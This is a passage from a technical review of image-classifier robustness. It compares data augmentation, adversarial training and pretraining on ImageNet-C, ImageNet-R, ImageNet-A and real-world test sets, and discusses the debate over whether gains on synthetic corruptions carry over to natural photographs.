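The results look like warped, smeared or miscoloured versions of the photograph, and the object is usually still recognisable. Since the distortion depends on both the image and the damage to the network, it varies far more than a rotation does.

Both networks contribute, since mCE was 64.0% with EDSR alone, 67.0% with CAE alone, and 60.4% with both. The networks' original training may not matter much, though. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a variant called Noise2Net, which uses small untrained networks with random weights. Its error on ImageNet-R was 57.6%, about the same as the 57.8% for EDSR and CAE together. Combining all three lowered the error to 56.0%.

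### Mixup, CutMix and PixMix

Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. If an image is 70% dog and 30% car, the network should give "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "car" 0.3. This encourages predictions that change gradually between one image and another. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label between them in proportion to area. Cutout blanks out a rectangle and leaves the label unchanged. With CutMix and Cutout, the network often has to recognise an object from whatever part is still visible.

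*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixed photographs with pictures that don't belong to any class. These were 14,230 fractals from the art website DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are images generated to strongly activate a particular unit in a network. The program starts with a training image and, half the time, alters it with a standard operation. It then does up to four rounds of mixing. In each round it takes either one of these pictures or a newly altered copy of the training image, and adds or multiplies it into the current image with random weights. The final image keeps the training image's label.

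The idea is that noise makes images more random but adds no structure, whereas fractals have contours, junctions and repeated shapes. An experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, partly supports this. The average error on corrupted images was 50.0% with ordinary training and 30.5% with the fractals and visualizations. Mixing in 300,000 ordinary photographs instead gave an error of 34.5%, and mixing in pictures from a version of StyleGAN, an image-generating network, gave 37.3%. The choice of pictures therefore matters, but even these two alternatives brought most of the gain.

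They also compared PixMix with other methods by training the same ResNet-50 for 90 more epochs with each. All figures in the table are error rates except mCE. ImageNet-C̄ is the test set of corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C.

| Training | Standard error | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-C̄, error | ImageNet-R, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cropping and mirroring | 23.9% | 78.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
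| Cutout | 22.6% | 76.9% | 60.2% | 64.8% |
| Mixup | 22.7% | 72.7% | 55.0% | 62.3% |
| CutMix | 22.9% | 77.8% | 59.8% | 66.5% |
| AugMix without the consistency loss | 22.8% | 71.0% | 56.5% | 61.7% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 25.4% | 70.9% | 57.6% | 58.5% |
| PixMix | 22.6% | 65.8% | 44.3% | 60.1% |

Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix without its consistency loss because the loss needs at least three times as much memory. This puts AugMix at some disadvantage in the comparison, since the loss is an important part of the method.

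### Adversarial training

Adversarial training computes a new misleading change to each image at every training step. The version in *The Many Faces of Robustness* could change each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels. Such training defends against attackers, but it also makes the network ignore faint patterns, and ignoring them might have helped with ordinary image damage.

On ImageNet, the network's standard error nearly doubled, to 46.2%, and its mCE rose to 94.0%. It made fewer mistakes than an ordinary ResNet-50 on frosted glass blur and pixelation, but more than AlexNet on fog.

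Whether adversarial training improves robustness to corruption on CIFAR-10 depends on the measure. Yin and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77% to 81% but made the mCE 8% worse. They calculated the mCE by dividing by the ordinary network's errors instead of AlexNet's. The ordinary network got only 5% of the brightness-altered images wrong and the adversarially trained one 13%, so the corruption error for brightness was about 255%, which outweighed large gains on other corruptions.

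### ResNet-50 on the three test sets

The next table combines results from *The Many Faces of Robustness* and *Natural Adversarial Examples*. The mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50 ranges from 76.7% to 80.6% in the papers above, so a method's score is best compared with the baseline from the same experiments.

| Training | Standard error | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-R, error | ImageNet-A, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
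| Ordinary | 23.9% | 76.7% | 63.9% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 94.0% | 68.6% | 1.7% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 68.3% | 62.1% | – |
| Stylized ImageNet | 25.4% | 69.3% | 58.5% | 2.0% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3% | 58.9% | 3.8% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4% | 57.8% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 3.9% |
| Cutout | – | – | – | 4.4% |
| Mixup | – | – | – | 6.6% |
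| CutMix | – | – | – | 7.3% |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered mCE by 23 points, while increasing ResNet-50's depth to 152 layers lowered it by 7. The combination also lowered error on ImageNet-R by nearly 11 points, twice as much as the extra depth did. It achieved both gains despite slightly lower standard accuracy.

On ImageNet-A, the same combination classified under 4% of images correctly, and the deeper network classified 6.1% correctly. CutMix did best among these methods, although in the PixMix experiments it hardly changed mCE and worsened results on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that methods that do well on synthetic shifts can have faults that ImageNet-A exposes.

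This isn't surprising, since a network gains little from ignoring noise or odd textures when the photographs are undamaged and the difficulty is often a small object in a cluttered scene. CutMix images contain parts of two objects, which is a little closer to that problem, but CutMix's lead is weak evidence that this helps. ImageNet-A's filtering exaggerates small differences in general accuracy, so the 1-point improvement in standard accuracy from CutMix in the PixMix experiments might be enough to explain its 5-point gain.

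### Fine detail and broad patterns

Averages over the 15 corruptions hide some large losses on individual ones. When Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with strong Gaussian noise, its accuracy rose from 45% to 70% on noisy ImageNet photographs, but fell from 57% to 47% on foggy ones and from 44% to 36% on those with altered contrast.

They explain this in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves carry edges, fine texture and grain. Both help with classification. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on only the low frequencies, which make pictures look like blobs of colour, and the networks still got over 30% of ImageNet images right. Networks trained and tested on only very high frequencies, which are almost invisible to people, got about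 50% right.

A corruption has a frequency profile too. If c(x) is the corrupted image, then c(x) − x is the change the corruption made. Let H be a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. The high-frequency share of the corruption is

share = ‖H(c(x) − x)‖² / ‖c(x) − x‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the pixel values. The share is large for noise and small for fog and contrast. Many blurs also mainly change the high frequencies, because they remove them.

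Yin and colleagues compared this share with how much each training method changed accuracy on CIFAR-10. Noise and adversarial training tended to help more when the share was higher, and did harm when it was low. They think both methods teach the network to ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones, which makes it vulnerable when fog alters the low ones. To test this, they put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a network trained without noise, and got the same pattern of gains and losses.

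The frequency account explains the effects of noise well, but it is much less useful for defending against fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequency profile as fog. If frequency were the full explanation, this should have protected the network against fog, but it made the network worse. At the highest severity, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images was 46%, compared with 74% for ordinary training. They suggest that natural images hold most of their information in the low frequencies, so a network can ignore the high ones but not the low ones.

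Training with noise doesn't always lower accuracy on fog and contrast. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tested speckle noise and found those scores almost unchanged. More varied augmentation can also avoid most of these losses. AutoAugment searches for the mix of operations that gives the best accuracy on ordinary images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations and tested it on 12 ImageNet corruptions. Accuracy improved on all of them except zoom blur, and the average rose from 51% to 59%. Accuracy on fog, which Gaussian noise had lowered, rose to 65%.

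### Augmentations that resemble the test

A different explanation for the gains is that some augmentations happen to look like the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, give the example of motion blur. They trained several networks on overlaid copies of an image, altering the copies with a different operation for each network but never with motion blur. Geometric operations such as shifting made the networks much better on motion-blurred images, but colour operations didn't help. Overlaid copies that have been shifted look a lot like motion blur.

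AugMix mixes copies of this kind. To keep the test corruptions out of training, it leaves out AutoAugment's contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout operations and uses no noise or blur. *The Many Faces of Robustness* also states that the augmentations in AugMix and DeepAugment are disjoint from the corruptions in ImageNet-C. This satisfies the benchmark's rule and is a good answer to the charge of training on the test, but it doesn't show that the augmented images look different from the corrupted ones. In the same paper, AugMix reduced ResNet-50's corruption error by 19 points on motion blur, its largest gain on any corruption, and by 1 point on fog.

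To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each image operation by its effect on the last hidden layer of a network. They apply the operation to a sample of images and average how far the layer's output moves. For an augmentation method, they then generate 100,000 random variations and find the one closest to the average effect of the corruption:

minimal sample distance = minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖

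Here f(a) is the effect of one augmentation, and the average runs over random versions of the corruption c. The measure uses the nearest variation instead of the typical one because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, networks trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise kept a low error on impulse noise until the mixture contained almost none of it.

They calculated the distance to each corruption for 512 augmentation methods, one for each subset of nine basic operations, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each method. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so methods closer to a corruption usually gave lower error on it. Brightness was an exception.

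The test on ImageNet-C̄ shows how much of each method's gain remains on dissimilar corruptions. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average error of 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C̄, so the two sets are about equally hard. The table gives each method's reduction in error in percentage points.

| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 5.7 | 1.9 |
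| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian, which trains on one of the original test corruptions, lost nearly all of its gain, while AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of theirs. Five networks that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop from the original corruptions to the new ones, so the new ones are unlikely to be simply harder.

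The gains on ImageNet-C̄ were also uneven. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by about 2 points on "inverse sparkles" and by 31 points on single-frequency noise, which overlays a regular wave pattern. All the methods did better on blue sample noise, which is conceptually similar to impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues calculated that without blue sample noise and one other corruption, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been hardly better than ordinary training.

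Resemblance to the test corruptions probably doesn't explain all of the progress on ImageNet-C, though. Stylized ImageNet's images look nothing like those corruptions, yet its gain shrank by two-thirds on ImageNet-C̄. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it helps mainly with fine-grained corruptions, which are rarer in ImageNet-C̄. PixMix, by contrast, gained 17 points on ImageNet-C̄. That may be a sign of more general robustness, or its fractals may resemble some of the wave-like corruptions in that set. We can't tell which from its scores alone.

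The same theory also gives a reason to prefer broad methods. Only a few training images need to resemble a corruption, and Mintun and colleagues found that adding many dissimilar augmentations did little harm. A method with many kinds of distortion is therefore more likely to cover a corruption nobody thought of. They recommend treating the augmentations as a training set and the corruptions as a test set. Both sets are tiny, with around ten basic augmentation operations and 15 corruptions, so it would be good practice to hold back more corruptions, dissimilar to these, for the final test.

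### Larger networks and recent work

Augmentation also helps larger networks. When *The Many Faces of Robustness* applied DeepAugment and AugMix to the 88-million-parameter ResNeXt-101, its mCE fell from 66.7% to 44.5% and its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 47.9%, nearly the same gains as for the smaller network. Accuracy on ImageNet-A again barely changed, rising from 10.2% to 11.5%.

The benefit of augmentation is less clear for networks trained on far more data. The same paper compares the augmented ResNeXt-101 with one pretrained on about a billion Instagram images. The augmented network did better on ImageNet-C, where the pretrained one had an mCE of 51.7%, and much worse on the other two sets. The comparison includes no network with both augmentation and this pretraining. Pretraining on varied images might already provide most of the benefit of augmentation, or the two benefits might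 add up, as those of size and augmentation do.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls data augmentation a dominant direction that consistently improves corruption robustness. That is fair for averages over many corruptions, but less so for single ones like fog. The paper also finds that features which withstand Gaussian noise or fog become scarcer in the network's deeper layers. Its method is meant to strengthen the network's more robust pathways.

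## Whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real photographs

Software generated all the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so a lower mCE is useful mainly if it also means fewer mistakes on real photographs. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. That same year, Hendrycks and colleagues tested this question on new sets of real images in *The Many Faces of Robustness* and concluded that the gains often do carry over.

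### The case against relying on synthetic tests

Taori and colleagues argue that a technique makes a classifier more robust only if it brings effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data beyond what standard accuracy predicts. They argue that people need this extra accuracy on unaltered photographs, because those are what a classifier in use receives, and that the techniques that provide it on corrupted images mostly fail to provide it on natural shifts. If they are right, researchers can't judge a technique from its ImageNet-C score alone. The two groups agree that performance on real images is the goal, and mainly dispute whether gains on corrupted images carry over to them.

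As evidence, Taori and colleagues calculated correlations between effective robustness on synthetic shifts and effective robustness on natural shifts for all the models except the standard ones. The correlation coefficient r is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfect line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in a perfect line as the other rises.

| Natural test set | r with image corruptions | r with adversarial attacks |
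|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst neighbouring frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |

A straight-line fit on robustness to corruptions accounts for only 6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 (r-squared = 0.06). The video sets are a partial exception, since robustness to attacks is a good predictor on the tests that use the worst neighbouring frame. This is probably because those tests, like attacks, use the most harmful of many tiny changes.

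Even a high correlation doesn't show that training on a corruption will help. Robustness to changes in colour saturation correlates with robustness on ImageNetV2 (up to 0.55) and on the video sets (up to 0.46). One network in the testbed, trained on images with altered saturation, lost only 1% of its accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary network. But on the video test it lost 18%, nearly as much as the ordinary network's 19%.

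An earlier video study by Gu and colleagues reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video frames and accuracy on colour corruptions, but Taori and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.5 after controlling for standard accuracy. They suggest that the earlier study didn't fully allow for standard accuracy, which raises both scores, and that their own more carefully cleaned video data may also have contributed to the difference.

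ImageNetV2 is a weak test of whether corruption training is useful, though. Its photographs were collected by repeating ImageNet's own procedure, so they have no particular noise, blur or artistic style that such training could counter. Almost all models also score close to the baseline on it. A ResNet-50 trained on fog had an effective robustness of −0.83 points, and one trained on motion blur, whose standard accuracy had fallen to 67.5%, had 1.49. When the differences are this small, chance variation can hide a real relationship. The low correlation is good evidence that corruption robustness doesn't help with every natural shift, but little can be inferred from it about noisy or blurred photographs.

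### The reply from ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues were responding to an early version of the other paper, from late 2019, which covered only ImageNetV2 and one video set. Their main counterexample was training with both DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through deliberately altered neural networks, and AugMix, which mixes chains of simple operations. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by nearly 11 points. Higher standard accuracy can't explain the gain, because the model's error on ordinary images of the same classes hardly changed, going from 7.9% to 8.0%.

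Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their testbed and confirmed the result. With DeepAugment and AugMix, effective robustness was 10.2 points for ResNet-50 and 11.2 for the larger ResNeXt-101. Relative robustness, calculated from the error rates in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, was 10.7 and 9.6 points, respectively. However, Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

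Methods other than augmentation also did well on ImageNet-R. The adversarially trained network with a noise-removing component had an effective robustness of 22.7 points, twice the figure for DeepAugment and AugMix. But the two networks of this kind in the testbed had standard accuracies of only 65% and 68%. The AdvProp model also beat the augmented ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet-R, by nearly 6 points of accuracy, but it started from a better network, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better.

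Adversarial training doesn't reliably help on renditions either, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had a relative robustness of −4.7 points.

The correlation between robustness to corruptions and results on ImageNet-R was 0.35 overall, but 0.76 among models with robustness techniques other than adversarial training. Robustness to corruptions accounted for 58% of the variation in that group, compared with 12% overall. A researcher choosing between two augmentation methods could therefore learn something from ImageNet-C about how they will do on renditions, but the score would be much less useful for comparing augmentation with adversarial training.

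Part of the disagreement comes from how strongly each side stated its claim. Hendrycks and colleagues present their result as evidence against the hypothesis that robustness techniques "cannot help with natural distribution shifts". One good counterexample is enough to refute that hypothesis. But the later version of the other paper claims only that existing techniques gave little or no improvement on the natural shifts available at the time, and it accepts that specific synthetic shifts may predict specific natural ones. ImageNet-R is an exception to the pattern, but it doesn't overturn the results on the other datasets.

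### Real blurry photographs

Results on ImageNet-R show that augmentation can help on real images, but a drawing is very different from a photograph with noise or blur. Real Blurry Images, the set of 1,000 photographs from Flickr, is a more direct check on ImageNet-C. The table compares average error on the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C with error on the real blurry photographs.

| ResNet-50 training, or other network | Standard error | Simulated blur, error | Real blur, error |
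|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| CBAM module | 22.4% | 62% | 56.5% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

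Every method that lowered error on the simulated blurs also lowered it on the real ones, and adversarial training raised it on both. The methods ranked nearly the same on the two kinds of blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave the best result on real blur, even though it had a slightly higher error on clean images than ordinary training, so better accuracy on clean images doesn't explain this gain either.

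The gains were much smaller on the real photographs, though. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered error by 20 points on simulated blur and by 7 on real blur. ResNet-152, without special augmentation, lowered error by 7 points on simulated blur and by 4.4 on real blur, where it matched AugMix and DeepAugment used separately. The simulated and real gains aren't strictly comparable, because the simulated results average five severities and nobody measured the severity of the real blur. Still, anyone who used the ImageNet-C scores to predict results on real blur would have expected augmentation to beat the deeper network clearly.

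With only 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the order of the networks in the middle of the ranking is unreliable. Some of the smaller gains may only reflect higher standard accuracy. CBAM, for example, improved accuracy on real blur by 0.09 on the logit scale, about the same as its 0.08 gain on the ImageNet validation set.

### Shopfronts and clothes

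Two more of the new sets gave mostly negative results. StreetView StoreFronts contains shopfronts cropped from Google StreetView images, which the classifier must sort into 20 business types, such as bakery, bank or pharmacy. The training set has 200,000 images taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a newer camera system. Each shifted test set changes only one of the year, the camera and the country.

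A ResNet-50 trained on images of North American shopfronts got 27.2% of ordinary test images wrong. Changing the camera raised this to 28.6%, and images from earlier years gave 27.7% and 28.3%, so there was little lost accuracy to recover. On images from France, the error rose to 56.7%. AugMix lowered it to 55.4%, but speckle noise, Stylized ImageNet and DeepAugment raised it to between 57.4% and 59.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues note that French shops differ visibly in architecture and design. Training on distorted images of North American shopfronts gives a network no examples of those differences. They tested only augmentation because they could keep each copy of the dataset for just 30 days, so the results don't show whether a larger model would have done better.

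DeepFashion Remixed tests recognition of 13 types of clothing, and one picture can contain several. Its scores are mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a network ranks pictures that contain a garment above those that don't. For each garment, the usual calculation sorts all the test images by the network's score for it. At each image that really contains the garment, it takes the precision, which is the share of images up to that point in the list that contain it:

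average precision = average over correct images of (number of correct images so far / position in the list)

Suppose three images contain a skirt and the network ranks them first, third and sixth. The precisions at those ranks are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72. The mAP is the mean of this average over all garments, and a perfect ranking would score 100%.

ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on ordinary test images and averaged 55.1 over eight shifted sets, which vary the garment's size, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. No method closed this 22.5-point gap, which stayed between 22.1 and 23.4 across all the networks tested because any gain on the shifted images came with a similar gain on ordinary ones. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that only performance on ordinary images seems to matter here, which is what Taori and colleagues would have predicted.

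Random Erasure deletes rectangles from the training images to imitate hidden clothing, but it raised ResNet-50's mAP on heavily hidden garments only from 41.2 to 42.6. Repainting the images in the style of artworks did slightly better, raising it to 43.2.

The average hides one large improvement. On clothes that nobody was wearing, mAP rose from 50.5 to 63.0 with pretraining and to 58.4 with the repainted images. Both gains are much larger than the roughly 3-point gains on ordinary images, so factors other than ordinary performance can also matter on this dataset.

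### The summary table and what it measures

Hendrycks and colleagues summarised their results with plus and minus signs in a 2021 version of the paper. A plus means there is evidence that the method helps, and a minus means there is either evidence that it doesn't or no evidence that it does.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | − |
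| Self-attention | + | + | − | − |
| Diverse data augmentation | + | + | + | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | − | − |

"The Many Faces of Robustness" calls its table highly simplified. Self-attention here means add-on modules such as CBAM and doesn't include vision transformers. Pretraining gets a minus on ImageNet-R because pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered ResNet-50's error by only 1.1 points. An expanded version of the table adds ImageNet-A and StoreFronts. Augmentation gets a minus on both, and the other three methods get a plus on ImageNet-A.

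The plus and minus signs in the table aren't all based on the same standard. Larger models get a minus on DeepFashion Remixed because ResNet-152 gained no more on the shifted images than on ordinary ones. On Real Blurry Images, CBAM gets a plus for lowering error by 2.2 points, although its higher standard accuracy seems to account for most or all of that. Some of the plus signs would probably disappear if every sign were based on effective robustness. If they were all based only on accuracy on the shifted images, larger models and augmentation would also get a plus on DeepFashion Remixed.

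The choice of natural test sets matters as much as the measure. Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if nobody altered the images, so the term covers blurry photographs, pictures of plush toys and pictures of French pharmacies, which have little else in common. A training method's success probably depends more on what changed in the images than on how they were made.

Each group's choice of images also favoured its own conclusion, whether or not anyone intended this. Real Blurry Images consists of blurry photographs, and about a quarter of ImageNet-C simulates blur. Reviewers screened out very blurry frames from the video sets in the other testbed, which removed some of the images on which corruption training was most likely to help.

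Gains on artificial corruptions seem to carry over when the real images differ from the training images in texture or fine detail, but mostly not when the objects, places or viewpoints differ. Hendrycks and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, and the results on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are consistent with it. Because this interpretation came after the results, the fairest test of it is on later datasets.

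### Later evidence on geography

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on two sets of household objects photographed around the world, DollarStreet (38,000 images from 54 countries) and GeoDE (61,000 images from six regions). They fitted a line relating the models' accuracy on each test set to their accuracy on ImageNet. Each extra percentage point on ImageNet went with an average of 1.44 extra points on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches, but only 0.53 on DollarStreet.

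The slower progress on DollarStreet shows that even a natural test set can be a poor guide to performance on another. It isn't evidence about corruptions in particular, because that comparison didn't include ImageNet-C.

The same paper gives some evidence on augmentation. It measures the gap in accuracy between Europe, where models did best, and Africa, where they did worst. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the gap was 15.2 points on DollarStreet and 5.0 on GeoDE. AugMix reduced these gaps to 14.2 and 3.1. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the DollarStreet gap to 13.5 but increased the GeoDE gap to 5.2. Richards and colleagues describe such improvements as limited. Since each result comes from a single network, changes of a point or less may be chance. AugMix had also been the only method that helped on French shopfronts, again by very little.

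Training on more representative images worked much better. Richards and colleagues took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer on DollarStreet. Its accuracy on other DollarStreet images rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the accuracy gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Accuracy on GeoDE also rose, from 65.4% to 77.0%, although the retraining used no GeoDE images. Since the rest of the network didn't change, it must already have been extracting most of the information needed for these gains. Much of the original error on DollarStreet, and some of the slow progress on that set, may therefore have come from a mismatch between its objects and ImageNet's class names.

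### Later comparisons of simulated and real damage

Synthetic benchmarks predict performance on natural test sets better when they cover more kinds of corruption. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* grouped 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions, by how closely robustness to one correlated with robustness to another. It then built thousands of small benchmarks from these corruptions and compared 21 networks' results on them with the same networks' results on natural test sets. The average correlation with ObjectNet was 0.70 for benchmarks with six corruptions from only two categories, 0.76 for those with one corruption from each of the six categories, and 0.80 for those with three from each. The corresponding figures for ImageNet-R were 0.64, 0.68 and 0.71.

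These correlations are far higher than 0.24, but they are based on the drop in accuracy instead of effective robustness. The researchers say they checked that the networks' standard accuracies were comparable, but the networks ranged from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 with extra pretraining data, so differences in general accuracy could still explain part of the result. The advantage of varied corruptions is more convincing, because it appeared on every natural set they tested, with the same networks and the same measure.

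*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. It compared their performance on clean scenes altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 3 and on real scenes photographed at night or in fog, rain or snow. The score was mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages the result over the classes.

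The average score on simulated corruptions correlated at 0.76 with the score on the real scenes. For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.87 between simulated and real snow but only 0.35 between simulated and real fog. Simulated frost correlated more strongly with real fog, at 0.68. The brightness corruption correlated at only 0.27 with night scenes, but it imitates changing daylight, not night.

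Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones on average, so researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. This conclusion is too strong because they compared raw scores without controlling for performance on clean images, and a better model will usually do better on both tests. The fog result also matters in practice, since a carmaker that relied on simulated fog could choose the wrong model for real fog. At most, the study supports using the average across simulated corruptions to rank models roughly.

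Realistic damage can also be produced with a camera. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed them again with different lighting, sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, producing the 202,000 images of ImageNet-ES. They report that existing digital augmentations don't cover these changes, and that adding real camera variations to training improved robustness on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. The set is hard to classify in the older dispute. It would be synthetic under Taori and colleagues' definition, because its images are existing ones altered to test robustness, but a real lens and sensor produced the damage.

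*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes research on synthetic corruptions and research on real cameras as largely independent. It adds that the camera studies usually lack a severity scale that matches the synthetic benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell whether a simulated fault and a real one are equally severe.

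## Pretraining on larger labelled datasets

Pretraining adds new photographs to a network's training data, whereas data augmentation alters existing ones. The network first learns to classify the images in a dataset larger than ImageNet. Researchers then replace its last layer with one that has an output for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and continue training on ImageNet, a stage called fine-tuning. The finished network predicts the same classes as one trained only on ImageNet, so researchers can test both on the same benchmarks.

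In 2018 it was unclear whether pretraining was worthwhile, because He et al. had found that on a large object-detection dataset, networks trained from scratch caught up with pretrained ones if they trained for long enough, even with a tenth of the data. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) argued that pretraining can make a network more robust even when it doesn't improve accuracy. They pretrained networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels square, fine-tuned them on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and attacked them with small changes to the pixels. Under attack, the pretrained networks were 57.4% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.8% and 24.3% for networks trained from scratch. Pretraining changed accuracy on unaltered images by at most 0.2 points.

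All these networks had adversarial training, and the benefit depended on using it during pretraining too. Pretraining on the extra images without attacking them gave no substantial protection.

Pretraining also helped when many of the CIFAR training labels were wrong. Averaged over the range from correct to random labels, it cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 28.7% to 15.9%. A network that trains for a long time on wrong labels starts to memorise them, but a pretrained network needs only brief fine-tuning, so it has less time to do this. Resistance to attacks and bad labels doesn't show how well a network will classify foggy images or drawings, however. To study that, researchers pretrained networks on much larger datasets and evaluated them on the ImageNet test sets.

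### Three larger datasets

ImageNet-21K is the full version of ImageNet, with about 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. It has roughly ten times as much labelled data as the commonly used version, and its creators collected both in the same way. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues call it the largest public database of labelled natural images they know of.

The other two datasets belong to Facebook and Google. Facebook's has about a billion Instagram images, roughly a thousand times the usual number, and uses people's hashtags as labels. Google's, called JFT-300M, has 300 million.

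The table shows the effects that Hendrycks and colleagues reported in *The Many Faces of Robustness* for pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K and a ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) on the Instagram images.

| Test | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with ImageNet-21K | ResNeXt-101 | ResNeXt-101 with Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set, error | 23.9% | 22.4% | 20.7% | 17.8% |
| ImageNet-C, mCE | 76.7% | 65.8% | 66.7% | 51.7% |
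| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 2.2% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet-R, error | 63.9% | 62.8% | 57.5% | 24.2% |
| Ordinary images of ImageNet-R's classes, error | 7.9% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.1% |

### ImageNet-21K on the three test sets

On ImageNet-C, pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped about as much as AugMix, which needs no new images and lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) to 65.3%. Higher accuracy on uncorrupted images explains only part of the gain from pretraining. The figures for the separate corruptions imply that corruption added about 37 percentage points to the error of the network without this pretraining and about 30 to that of the pretrained network.

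Corruption error fell by 18 to 20 points on the three kinds of noise, 18 on contrast and 23 on pixelation, but by only 4 or 5 on frost, fog, brightness, elastic transformation and frosted glass blur. Training with noise produces a partly similar pattern, but it doesn't usually help with contrast.

Pretraining raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 11.41%. The filtering against ResNet-50 exaggerates this gain but probably doesn't account for all of it. ResNet-152, which is slightly more accurate than the pretrained ResNet-50 on the validation set, gets only 6.1% of ImageNet-A right. Still, Res2Net-50 reached 14.6% with no extra data, and Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were the more promising route.

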